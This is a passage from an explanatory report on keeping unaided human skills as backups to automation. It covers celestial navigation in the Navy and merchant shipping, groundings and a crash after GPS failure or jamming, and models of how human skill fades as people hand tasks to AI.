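The results do not show that automation had eroded the officers' skills. Many had probably never learned them well. In 2003 the Navy replaced its months-long classroom course for new surface warfare officers with self-study on compact discs aboard ship. It later brought back some classroom teaching, but the new course was much shorter. The Navy also had no earlier test to compare the results with. And the exercises covered ship handling and collision avoidance, so they did not test whether anyone could use a sextant.

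The Navy responded with more simulator training and more testing. It opened two Mariner Skills Training Centers, in San Diego and Norfolk, in October 2020 as a direct result of the review, according to *A new era of maritime excellence*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. It also introduced assessments at set points in an officer's career, some of which the officer must pass to continue. These assessments set a minimum standard of performance, which fits the problem better than adding course hours would. The Navy could check whether the new training has helped by repeating the 2018 exercises with another random sample of officers and assessors who apply the same standard.

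### What merchant officers must know

Merchant ships never formally abandoned celestial navigation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets minimum standards for ships' officers in its 1978 convention on training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW). In the detailed code that accompanies the convention, Part A is binding and Part B is guidance.

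Part A requires deck officers to be able to determine the ship's position using celestial bodies and to find the errors of its compasses "using celestial and terrestrial means" (quoted in Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, *The Prudent Mariner's Insurance Policy*, 2025). Under the code, they should also check their main source of position at suitable intervals by another method. Close to shore, they can do this with radar or by taking bearings of landmarks, but far out at sea there is often little to use except the sky.

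Part B recommends training that runs from adjusting the sextant to plotting the fix. It allows an electronic almanac and software for the calculations. An officer trained this way could navigate without satellites but perhaps not without a computer, so whether the skill counts as unaided depends on which equipment has failed.

An officer has to demonstrate these abilities to get a certificate, but not to renew it. Officers must renew their certificates every five years, and one usual way is to show 12 months of sea service in that time. This is a recency rule, much like the 90-day rule for airline pilots, and an officer could meet it for an entire career without using a sextant again.

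Many probably do. The average merchant ship's sextant rarely leaves its drawer unless the captain insists, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Looking to the heavens once more*. Some ships may not have one. SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, does not require ships to carry a sextant, as Norway pointed out to IMO in its *Proposal to amend Tables A-II/1, A-II/2 and A-II/3 in the STCW Code*. The rules therefore require officers to learn celestial navigation as a backup without requiring ships to carry the sextant they would need for it.

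### The argument over deleting celestial navigation

During the previous major review of STCW, which ended in 2010, Norway argued that the code should drop outdated requirements to make room for new ones. It suggested celestial navigation as a candidate, but IMO kept that requirement.

The current review has reopened the question. Before drafting any changes, IMO listed 416 "gaps" in the convention and code, which it published in *Comprehensive Review of the 1978 STCW Convention and Code* (2025). Several concern celestial navigation, and they support different conclusions.

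| Gap numbers | What the entry calls for |
|---|---|
| 125 and 140 | Review the requirements for celestial navigation, with modernisation as the stated aim for junior officers |
| 126 and 141 | Adjust the training, taking compass errors into account |
| 127 | Review the methods for finding position, including celestial navigation and the old radio systems Loran and Decca |
| 128 | Revise competences to reflect new technology, such as celestial navigation software |
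| 129 | Delete references to celestial navigation, sextants and checking the compass by the sun or stars |
| 143 | Make senior officers aware of jamming and false satellite signals |

These entries are topics for discussion, and IMO has not agreed to any of the changes. They still show how widely the participants disagree. One would remove celestial navigation altogether, while another addresses the kind of satellite failure in which celestial navigation would be most useful.

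The main argument for deletion is that training time is limited. Cadets now have to learn electronic charts, cybersecurity and new fuels, and time spent on the sextant leaves less for those subjects. If ships do not carry sextants and officers never practise, much of the teaching is also wasted, because the officers will have forgotten it by the time they need it.

Supporters of celestial navigation reply that it is the only widely taught way to fix a ship's position in the open ocean using no outside signal except starlight. Liubarets makes this case for merchant ships in *Celestial Navigation as the Emergency GNSS Backup* (2024). A UK working group that reviewed the cadet syllabus also called the sextant essential and recommended keeping it. Its report, *Deck* (2023), suggested adding a practical exercise at sea.

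INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, has proposed a new competence for working without reliable satellite signals, because it worries that officers trust the electronic chart display too much while jamming is increasing. Such a competence would not need to prescribe a method. An officer might use radar, depth soundings, estimates from speed and heading, or a sextant, depending on where the ship was. This seems better than either dropping the celestial navigation requirement or leaving it as it is, provided the test includes a position far from land.

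Compass checks should be considered separately from sextant fixes. An officer checks a compass by comparing its bearing of the sun with the sun's calculated direction, which is quick and doesn't require a sextant. The check is useful even when GPS is working, because GPS by itself shows where a ship is, not which way it is pointing. An unnoticed error of one degree takes a ship about a mile off course for every 60 miles it steers by that compass. Dropping this skill along with sextant fixes would save little time and remove a check that officers can use every day.

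IMO will not settle the matter soon. India submitted two papers in response to entries that include celestial navigation, generally aiming to add new competences and remove outdated ones, according to INTERCARGO's *Pre-Brief for the twelfth session of the IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element* (2026), a briefing for dry cargo shipowners. In February 2026, the sub-committee discussed, among other questions, how much celestial navigation training officers still need, according to the classification society DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)* (2026).

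The main provisional results listed in The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) do not include a decision on it, but they do include a plan to let trainees replace up to three months of sea time with simulator training. This could give cadets fewer opportunities to take sights from a moving deck but more practice at handling a satellite failure. Discussions resume in spring 2027. IMO does not expect to finalise any part of the review before summer 2030 or to adopt the amendments before late that year.

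### How merchant ships gave up Morse code

For most of the twentieth century, large ships on international voyages had to carry a radio operator who knew Morse code. Operators listened for distress calls on a shared frequency, 500 kilohertz, and a ship in trouble depended on somebody within range hearing and understanding its signal.

In 1988, IMO adopted a replacement, the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS). To call for help, an officer presses a protected button, and the equipment transmits a digital message that identifies the ship and usually gives its position. Nearby ships and rescue centres ashore receive it automatically. A separate floating beacon can alert rescuers by satellite if the ship sinks before anyone reaches the button. Ships introduced the system gradually from February 1992, and it took full effect on 1 February 1999. After that, the international rules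 no longer required merchant ships to use Morse for radio distress calls.

The changeover led crews to send large numbers of false alerts by mistake, and it left most ships without a specialist who could repair a radio at sea. Regulators dealt with the false alerts through better equipment, procedures and training, and did not bring back Morse.

STCW still requires deck officers to be able to send and receive the Morse distress signal SOS by flashing light and to recognise single-letter signals. IMO's current review lists visual signalling as another subject to modernise.

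### Why the Navy brought back one skill and shipping let the other go

The international rules for the new distress system require a ship to have at least two separate and independent ways of sending an alert to shore, as well as a reserve power supply. GPS navigation had no such backup when the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation. A ship might carry several receivers, but they all depended on the same satellites. Rogers's complaint that there was no backup would have been much weaker if the Navy had kept a second system that worked without GPS.

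Morse also requires someone at the other end, so a ship gains little by keeping the skill once coast stations and other ships have stopped listening. A navigator can use a sextant without anyone else's cooperation, so the Navy could restore celestial navigation by itself, one school at a time. Reviving Morse as a distress system would require shipping to restore a worldwide network of listeners.

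A second machine gives less protection when an adversary can disable both. If two independent radios each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a voyage, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if an enemy can jam both at once, they are likely to fail together, probably during a battle or some other emergency. The Navy had to plan for this, while merchant ships calling for help rarely had to worry about it. That difference has narrowed now that jamming affects merchant ships too. The distress system also partly depends on satellite navigation, which normally supplies the position in a GMDSS alert.

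Both skills took a lot of labor to maintain, so labor alone does not explain why they fared differently. Morse required a trained specialist on every large ship, and shipowners could save that salary once deck officers could operate the new equipment. Celestial navigation needs no extra crew member, but it takes a lot of time. In an account republished in *Back to Basics* (2025) by the Libertarian Institute, an opinion site, one Navy navigator reports that calculating the fixes by hand took three to four hours a day, and that two people had to be on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day. Software can do the calculations, but the navigator then relies on a computer again.

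The Navy reduced the training burden by giving most new officers only a few hours of theory, while navigators and quartermasters learned to do celestial navigation. A ship can manage with two or three people who can fix its position this way, as long as one of them is always aboard and they all keep practising. On smaller ships the navigator is often a fairly junior officer, which is partly why the Navy now trains an experienced enlisted sailor to serve as assistant navigator.

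## What crews fall back on when satellite navigation fails

The US Navy brought back celestial navigation in case satellite navigation failed. In two well-documented groundings that followed such a failure, the ships had easier backups working on the bridge, but the officers did not use them until it was too late.

### Lost, jammed and faked signals

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they arrive. A receiver can lose them for ordinary reasons, such as a broken antenna cable or a tall building in the way. *Jamming* drowns out the signals with radio noise, and *spoofing* imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position.

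Some interference is unintentional. The Boeing presentation *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) lists unregulated or faulty transmitters and rare atmospheric disturbances as causes.

A jammed receiver normally stops giving a valid position, so the crew know they need another method, but a spoofed receiver may keep showing a position with no sign of a fault. The crew can then discover the error only by checking that position against an independent source, and they have little reason to do so. They would probably notice a jump of 100 miles, but a slow drift looks like normal progress.

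The US Army evidently considers a false GPS position worse for civilian aircraft than no position. Some of its tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico involve spoofing, the broadcast of fake GPS signals, and it surrounds the range with powerful jammers so that those signals cannot mislead civilian aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*.

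Losing the signal can also leave a crew with a false position. Many navigation systems respond to a loss by *dead reckoning*, which means estimating the present position from the last known one, using heading and speed. If the crew don't notice the switch to dead reckoning, they are no better off than if someone had spoofed the signal.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Roughly 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna began to separate from its connector, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver chirped for one second and switched to dead reckoning. Its small screen showed "DR" and "SOL", meaning the receiver had no valid satellite position, but it still displayed a latitude and longitude.

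The autopilot did not detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot. At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

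The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both estimates used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

The captain also required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the electronic display but did not independently check it. The officers would still have complied with a rule requiring hourly manual plots.

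They had several independent ways to find the error.

| Check | What it could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a receiver for land-based radio signals | The ship's true position | The officers plotted every fix from GPS and treated Loran-C as a backup |
| Depth sounder | Unexpectedly shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The alarm was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
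| Radar | Nantucket, less than 10 miles away | The second officer had one radar on, with its range set to 6 miles |
| Buoys marking the shipping lane | That the ship was outside the lane | The chief officer took a different buoy on radar for the first one; the second officer missed the next and told the captain he had seen it |
| Lookouts | Red lights on Nantucket, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |

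The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles a few hours later. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

The officers relied on GPS, but the accident does not show that they were unable to navigate without it. Reading a position from Loran-C takes little more skill than reading one from GPS, and the captain found the error soon after the ship grounded. The NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable service may have convinced the officers that a second source was unnecessary. Its probable cause included their overreliance on automation, inadequate training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. More practice with a sextant would not have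 directly addressed any of these.

### The Marco Polo

The Royal Majesty's crew had only a brief chirp and a few letters on a screen to warn them, but in 2023 the officers of the ferry Marco Polo made much the same mistake despite repeated alarms.

A ferry was sailing along Sweden's south coast on 22 October with 75 people aboard. At 02:00, outdated software caused the date in one of its two GPS receivers to jump back to March 2004, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025). The electronic chart and the radars rejected the receiver's data, and alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them all but took no further action.

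The failure coincided with a change of watch. The outgoing officer knew that one receiver had lost its position and assumed his replacement knew too. The new officer thought the problem affected only one radar. The electronic chart had switched to dead reckoning, which was calculated for a drift to starboard. The ferry was drifting to port, so it moved steadily further west of its planned route.

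In thick fog, a ship passed on the wrong side of an island and struck a shoal at 17 knots. The crew felt strong vibrations but did not realise what had happened, and the ship continued for 11 minutes before running hard aground. Its damaged tanks leaked heavy fuel oil along the coast.

The captain told the Swedish rescue centre that the ship was drifting in water 30 metres deep, because the electronic chart still showed that. The centre's operator could see the true position because the ship's second GPS receiver had worked throughout and was supplying the AIS transmitter, which broadcasts the ship's position to other ships and stations ashore. The captain realised the chart display was wrong only after the centre asked him to check a paper chart, nearly an hour and a half after the second grounding.

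The crew could have switched the navigation system to the working receiver with a selector at the chart table. One of the radars also showed the ship passing between the island and the mainland. The echo sounder, which measures depth, had been off since departure. The ship carried up-to-date paper charts, which were compulsory as a backup, but nobody had plotted its position on them.

The Swedish investigators blamed both the crew's reliance on a single method and inadequate procedures for navigating safely after the loss of GPS. They found no evidence that satellite interference had caused the failure. The case is a warning that required backups can go unused. The ship carried the required charts, but they didn't help the crew until someone ashore told the captain to look.

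### How common interference has become

Aircraft now lose satellite navigation often. IATA estimated 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). One flight can lose the signal more than once, so the share of flights affected may be lower than 5.9 per cent. Most of the growth seems to have come before 2025. In a February risk assessment, IATA (2026) found only a slight increase from 2024 to 2025, though it expected some late reports.

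Reported spoofing of aircraft rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while reported jamming rose by 67 per cent, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). *GNSS Interference*, by the training company FlightSafety, cites an FAA figure from June 2025 of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide. Some of the rise in spoofing reports may reflect greater awareness, since crews who have heard of spoofing are more likely to recognise and report it.

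The problem has spread beyond the Middle East and eastern Europe. Airports in India have logged almost 2,000 incidents since 2023, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. Signal losses have increased significantly since September 2025 in the airspace of Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean, according to IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026), presented to an ICAO meeting.

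Figures for ships are harder to compare. Maritime authorities reported that jamming and spoofing had intensified around the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025, according to a ship insurer's notice, *Safety Alert* (Forbes-Gearey, 2025). The maritime data company Windward calculated that affected ships' reported positions jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, up from 600 kilometres in late 2024. These averages don't show how many ships were affected, and a crew would almost certainly notice an error of 6,300 kilometres.

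### A grounding blamed on interference

Windward also concluded that spoofing probably caused the container ship MSC Antonia to run aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025 (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Two days later, Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported that another tracking company blamed jamming. But that company described fake signals giving the crew a false position, which is spoofing, so the two explanations differ mainly in terminology.

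Both companies worked from AIS data. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship at one point appeared to be about 80 kilometres inland. This false position is good evidence of interference but weaker evidence that interference caused the grounding. No navigator would believe a position in the desert, and the Marco Polo case showed that a ship's AIS and chart display can use different receivers. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know what the officers saw and which other methods they tried.

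Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* reported shortly after the accident that the cause was officially still under investigation and that the owners had not commented. Investigators do not appear to have published any findings since, so the grounding is not reliable evidence of whether the crew had kept their other navigation skills.

### The jammed air ambulance

An air ambulance that had lost GPS over New Mexico, a Beechcraft King Air, flew into a mountain shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026 while heading for the airport at Ruidoso, killing all four people aboard. The US military was jamming GPS in the area. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) does not give a probable cause.

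When an air traffic controller told a King Air crew that they were 1,000 feet too high, they replied that they had lost GPS and asked for a heading to fly, according to AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*. They had first requested a GPS approach, then changed to the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams to guide aircraft to the runway. The controller sent them north and told them to expect right turns to line up with the runway, but they turned left, towards the airport and high ground. About 31 nautical miles out, they reported seeing Ruidoso and received clearance for a visual approach. The night was moonless, and they hit a ridge at 9,950 feet.

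Within about 15 minutes, the crew turned to a controller, then a ground-based instrument landing system (ILS) and finally their own eyesight. Flying by eye needs no equipment, but it was probably the most dangerous of the three, because pilots can see a lit town from far away without seeing a dark ridge in between. The ILS was not a proper option either, because the rules did not allow an instrument approach while the airport's weather broadcast was out of service.

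It is uncertain whether jamming caused the crash. At the controllers' request, the military stopped jamming for a few minutes before the crew reported seeing Ruidoso. Controllers then said jamming could resume because the King Air was flying visually. The pilots had received a warning to expect interference, but it described the affected area by coordinates and a radius, and they had less than an hour to prepare for the flight.

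Three other aircraft reported losing GPS while the controller was handling the King Air. One of their crews had trouble identifying a ground navigation aid and needed extra help, a problem related to the errors Casner's pilots made when navigating by beacon. The controller was the backup for several crews at once and had limited attention to give them.

The controllers' equipment also depended partly on GPS. Aircraft broadcast their GPS positions to controllers through a system called ADS-B, and the King Air's ADS-B data had large gaps during the jamming. The FAA is keeping its radars partly for this reason.

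### The radio beacons kept as a backup

The FAA's main ground-based backups need very different amounts of skill. Many airliners can use Distance Measuring Equipment (DME), which lets the aircraft's computer calculate a position from its distances to several ground stations, so the crew can continue much as before. Aircraft without this equipment have to fly from one VOR beacon to the next, or divert to an airport with an approach that does not need GPS. The FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)* describes a reduced network of these beacons as a backup for GPS outages.

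The FAA originally planned to cut the number of VOR radio beacons in the contiguous United States from 896 to 590 by 2030, according to its *VOR MON Program* (2021). The remaining beacons would provide nearly continuous coverage from 5,000 feet above the ground, except in the western mountains, and aircraft would have a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. By April 2026 the FAA had shut down 215 VORs. It planned to end the programme early, that July, because of limited funding and other priorities, and would keep more beacons than originally planned, according to *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026).

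Keeping more beacons does not guarantee that they will work. Most of the FAA's VOR and DME equipment is over 30 years old, and the agency has no contract for replacing VORs. One of its options is to strip parts from some beacons to repair others. Coverage also still has gaps, and the network has become too complicated for every pilot to work out where the gaps are, according to the FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026). This proposal from the beacon programme recommends shading them on pilots' charts.

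Some aircraft cannot use the beacons, because private aircraft with an enhanced type of GPS receiver do not have to carry a VOR receiver. The FAA's manual for pilots advises those with VOR and ILS equipment to stay proficient in using it.

The backup therefore works only if the FAA maintains the VOR beacon, the aircraft's owner installs a receiver, and the pilot practises. Requiring pilots to practise VOR navigation would do little for those whose aircraft have no receiver or whose usual routes cross a gap in coverage.

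### Celestial navigation and unrecorded successes

There appears to be no well-documented case of a crew using celestial navigation to recover from an unplanned failure of satellite navigation in normal service. Navy crews have practised it, but in an exercise everyone knows that GPS is off.

Celestial navigation would have been little use to the Marco Polo in fog, or to an air ambulance on a flight of a few minutes. It might have helped the Royal Majesty in mid-ocean, because if the ship drifted steadily, it was about eight miles off course by dawn on 10 June, far more than the usual error of a good star fix. But the log recorded cloudy skies later that day, and officers who did not check the Loran-C receiver properly were unlikely to use a sextant.

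These accidents are a poor guide to how often crews cope. If IATA's rate applied to all 38.7 million flights in 2025, aircraft lost GPS more than two million times that year. Yet AOPA thought the King Air crash might be the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. Nearly all the other flights evidently continued safely, but the totals do not show how many crews needed unaided skills. On many airliners, motion sensors or DME would have taken over automatically, and on other flights the signal may have returned before the crew had to act.

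Voluntary reports add some detail but cover few of these events. AOPA found only 40 reports of GPS interference from 2025 in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of crews' own incident reports. Cases where a ship's crew caught the error are probably even harder to find, because an officer who notices a wrong position and switches to radar has no accident to report. Several other ships had the same receiver fault as the Marco Polo, and comparing how their crews responded would show more about the value of retained skills than another detailed account of a single grounding.

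## Models that calculate how much unaided skill to keep

Regulators and navies have mostly set practice requirements by convention or judgement, because nobody had worked out how much practice it takes to keep a given level of skill. In two papers from 2026, researchers tried to calculate what is needed. In March, Park, Kim and Han asked in *The enrichment paradox* how capable AI can become before people lose their skills altogether. In September, Gan and Gan started from the errors people must be able to catch without their usual machine and worked back to the skill this takes. Both papers' main results come from calculations with assumed values, not from following real people over time.

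### Measuring how well people detect errors

Gan and Gan use the example of an organisation whose staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty changes that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags. Neither rate measures skill by itself, since a reviewer who flagged every change would have a perfect hit rate.

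The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two. Suppose every change looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags anything above a certain level of suspicion. Plotted on a graph, the sound changes form one bell curve and the faulty changes form another, further to the right. The index is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

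d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.282 for 90 per cent and −1.645 for 5 per cent. A reviewer who catches half the errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of 1.645, and one who guesses has a d′ of 0. Flagging more items out of caution raises both rates but leaves d′ the same.

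The model measures skill as d′ squared because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. A reviewer's total is the sum of an untrained baseline, the skill gained from training and practice, and the checker's contribution. The baseline is assumed to be 0.25, at which people catch only about 13 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

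Extra evidence helps less when someone already has plenty. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25 to d′ squared, untrained people catch 47 per cent of errors, and one unit of skill raises that to 59 per cent. With a strong checker that contributes 16, they catch 99.1 per cent, and the same unit of skill raises that to only 99.4 per cent. Practice costs the same in both cases, so an organisation weighing costs against errors will pay for less of it when its checker is strong.

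Gan and Gan calculated what such an organisation would do over many periods. In their illustration, each organisation bears all the losses from missed errors and correctly anticipates how skill will fade. The checker works normally for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Skill above baseline | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
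|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real organisation. The assumptions include a 15 per cent loss of skill each period and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It holds in the model whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent, or when untrained people using the checker already catch at least half the errors. It would not hold for a tool that makes expert judgement more valuable, for instance by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret.

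Bainbridge expected operators to lose skill because automation took away their practice. The organisations in this model deliberately let skill decline because the checker is accurate, even if it fails no less often. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) describe a different incentive. A firm keeps human skill for the times when AI fails, and a more reliable AI makes those times rarer.

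Keeping so little skill may be reasonable. Averaged over periods when the checker works and when it fails, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. Its combined cost of errors, practice and training is also about 60 per cent lower when both start with the same skill. But when the checker fails, it misses 41.3 per cent of errors, against 23.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. The strongest checker is therefore the better choice for reducing total errors, but concern about performance in an emergency is a reason to require a minimum level of unaided skill.

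In the illustration, requiring every organisation to be able to catch half the errors without its checker would add nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers. It would add about 15 per cent with the strongest checker, where costs are lower to begin with. The case for such a minimum is stronger when the errors also harm other people. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 per cent of the harm, it keeps so little skill that it catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50 per cent.

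An uptime figure alone is a poor guide to how much skill an organisation will have when it needs it, because the pattern of failures also matters. A checker that is down a fifth of the time might have many short interruptions or a few long ones. If the interruptions are long, an organisation has more reason to rebuild skill once one begins, but less reason to maintain it while the checker is working.

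### Calculating the reserve

If reviewers must catch 90 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate while the checker is off, they need a d′ of 2.926 (1.282 + 1.645, apart from rounding). Its square is 8.56, and subtracting the untrained baseline of 0.25 leaves a required skill of 8.31. That is about 3.4 times the skill that the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps.

A skill level of 8.31 on the day of the failure is not enough if skill fades faster than the organisation can replace it. In a separate example, Gan and Gan assume that people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation then has to make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has, one immediately and three more before the training helps. Reviewers who started at 8.31 would fall to 6.06 by the fourth round, when they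 would catch about 81 per cent of errors.

To have enough skill left in the fourth round, they must start with more:

8.31 ÷ 0.9³ = 8.31 × 1.372 ≈ 11.4

With that reserve they catch about 96 per cent of errors at first and 90 per cent in the fourth round. If skill faded by 15 per cent a period, as in the illustration with three checkers, the reserve would have to be 13.5. A period could be a week or a year in this calculation, so turning the figure of 11.4 into a practice schedule would require measuring how fast people forget.

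The reserve can be smaller if trainees who started earlier are about to qualify, if qualified help is on its way, or if checking by hand during the failure maintains people's skills. That last condition is plausible for a reviewer with a steady flow of work, but it would not have helped the pilots of Air France 447, who had about four minutes before the crash.

### Using something other than human skill

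An organisation may not need much of a human reserve if it can put off decisions until the checker returns, suspend the affected service or bring in outside experts in time. Bainbridge also preferred a safe shutdown where possible, and most software teams can shut down safely.

A second checker also reduces the skill required. If a backup contributed 2.25 to d′ squared, like the weakest checker in the illustration, the requirement would fall from 8.31 to 6.06. The subtraction is valid only if the backup's evidence is independent of the reviewers'. Gan and Gan warn that a reviewer and a second AI model might both rely on the same incorrect reference material. The Royal Majesty's autopilot and GPS receiver had a similar problem.

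Reviewers can also flag more items. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent of sound changes roughly halves the skill needed to catch 90 per cent of errors, from 8.31 to 4.26. With no added skill, the organisation with the strongest checker would catch 50.6 per cent of errors when that checker failed, instead of 21.5 per cent. Reviewers would have more work, since 1,000 sound changes would produce 200 false alarms instead of 50, but for a short interruption this may well take less effort than years of practice.

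### Replacing the assumptions with test results

An organisation could measure most of the assumed numbers. It could plant known errors in work that it has otherwise verified, then test its reviewers with the checker on and off. The test with the checker off measures their unaided skill, and repeating it after different amounts of practice shows how fast that skill fades. Training records show how long a newcomer takes to become competent.

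The same tests can reveal problems that practice would not fix. If people using the checker do worse than expected from their unaided skill and the checker's accuracy, they may be deferring to it, or both may be relying on the same evidence. If the checker's score drops on fresh cases, it has begun to fail without warning.

Such a test needs many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the standard error of d′² for one reviewer is about 0.8, which is small enough to distinguish the intermediate organisation's total of 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need for 90 per cent detection. But a typical loss over one period is only 0.37. To detect it reliably, an organisation would have to average over about 75 reviewers, each tested twice, even if they all lost skill at a similar rate. Few teams are that large, so most would have to wait several periods between tests or pool their results with other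 organisations.

### A model in which skill and delegation affect each other

Park and colleagues, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, describe a whole population rather than one organisation. They track people's skill, *H*, and the share of tasks that people hand to AI, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the change in skill over time:

change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

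The part before the minus sign is learning, which depends on a learning rate, α, and on the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − *D*. People learn slowly when they have little skill to build on or when they are near the maximum and have little left to gain. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people relearn from nothing through teaching. The rest of the equation is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

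The paper lists 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β as its baseline values. With skill at 0.8 and half of all tasks delegated, practice adds about 0.004 in one time step and forgetting removes 0.012, so skill falls by 0.008. If delegation stayed at one half, skill would eventually settle at about 0.41. But delegation changes too:

change in *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

*K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when *K* exceeds their own skill, at a rate set by γ. They also copy each other, to a degree set by δ and the population's average delegation, *D̄*. As their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate more and practise less.

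The copying term is never negative, so it pushes people towards delegation even when they are better at the task than the AI. The model leaves out professions that look down on members who rely on the machine, and airlines that encourage hand-flying.

### The claimed tipping point near 0.85

When *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all skill and delegate everything. Their starting point determines which outcome they reach. When *K* reaches 1, the full-skill outcome stops being stable.

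The figure of 0.85 comes instead from a simulation of 100 people with random variation in their skill and delegation. Park and colleagues ran it 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI capability between 0.50 and 0.99, with 200 steps in each run. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.8 when AI capability was below 0.80. It was 0.594 at a capability of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues define the tipping point as the capability at which average final skill falls most steeply.

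The tipping point's location probably depends a good deal on the assumption that everyone starts with a skill of about 0.8. People start out more skilled than an AI with a capability below 0.8, which discourages them from delegating to it, but an AI above 0.8 is more skilled than they are from the first step. If people started at 0.6, the tipping point would probably come at a lower AI capability.

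Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove something close to this for a similar pair of equations. In their model, whether people keep or lose skill depends on both their starting skill and their starting reliance on AI, and a curve separates the two outcomes. Better AI moves the curve so that more people lose skill, and beginners are especially vulnerable. The level of AI capability at which people begin to lose skill therefore differs from person to person.

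The simulation also depends on the scope of the AI, which Park and colleagues set at 70 per cent of tasks. The printed equations have no term for scope, so readers cannot reproduce the 0.85 from them alone. When the team varied scope and the other settings one at a time, the tipping point ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92, though they note that these checks used different baseline values from an earlier round of work.

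#### Whether the loss is permanent

Park and colleagues describe the loss of skill as practically irreversible and say that a society that delegated for a decade might need centuries to recover. They calculate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps to reach a skill of 0.5 after all AI is removed, but their own equation gives about 92. The longer estimate appears to assume that learning stays as slow as it is at the very beginning, when in fact it speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same value of ε.

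At the baseline forgetting rate, the skill of people who delegated everything would fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in about 70 steps, so recovery in this model is not much slower than decline. People stay at low skill because they have no reason to stop delegating while the AI is available. The US Navy recovered a lost skill within a few years, but it relied on teachers elsewhere who had kept it up.

### What mandatory practice achieves in the model

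Park and colleagues then simulated rules requiring people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with AI capability set at 0.9. The last column of the table below compares each result with the starting skill of 0.8.

| Mandatory practice | Skill at the end | Improvement over no rule | Starting skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | – | 80% |
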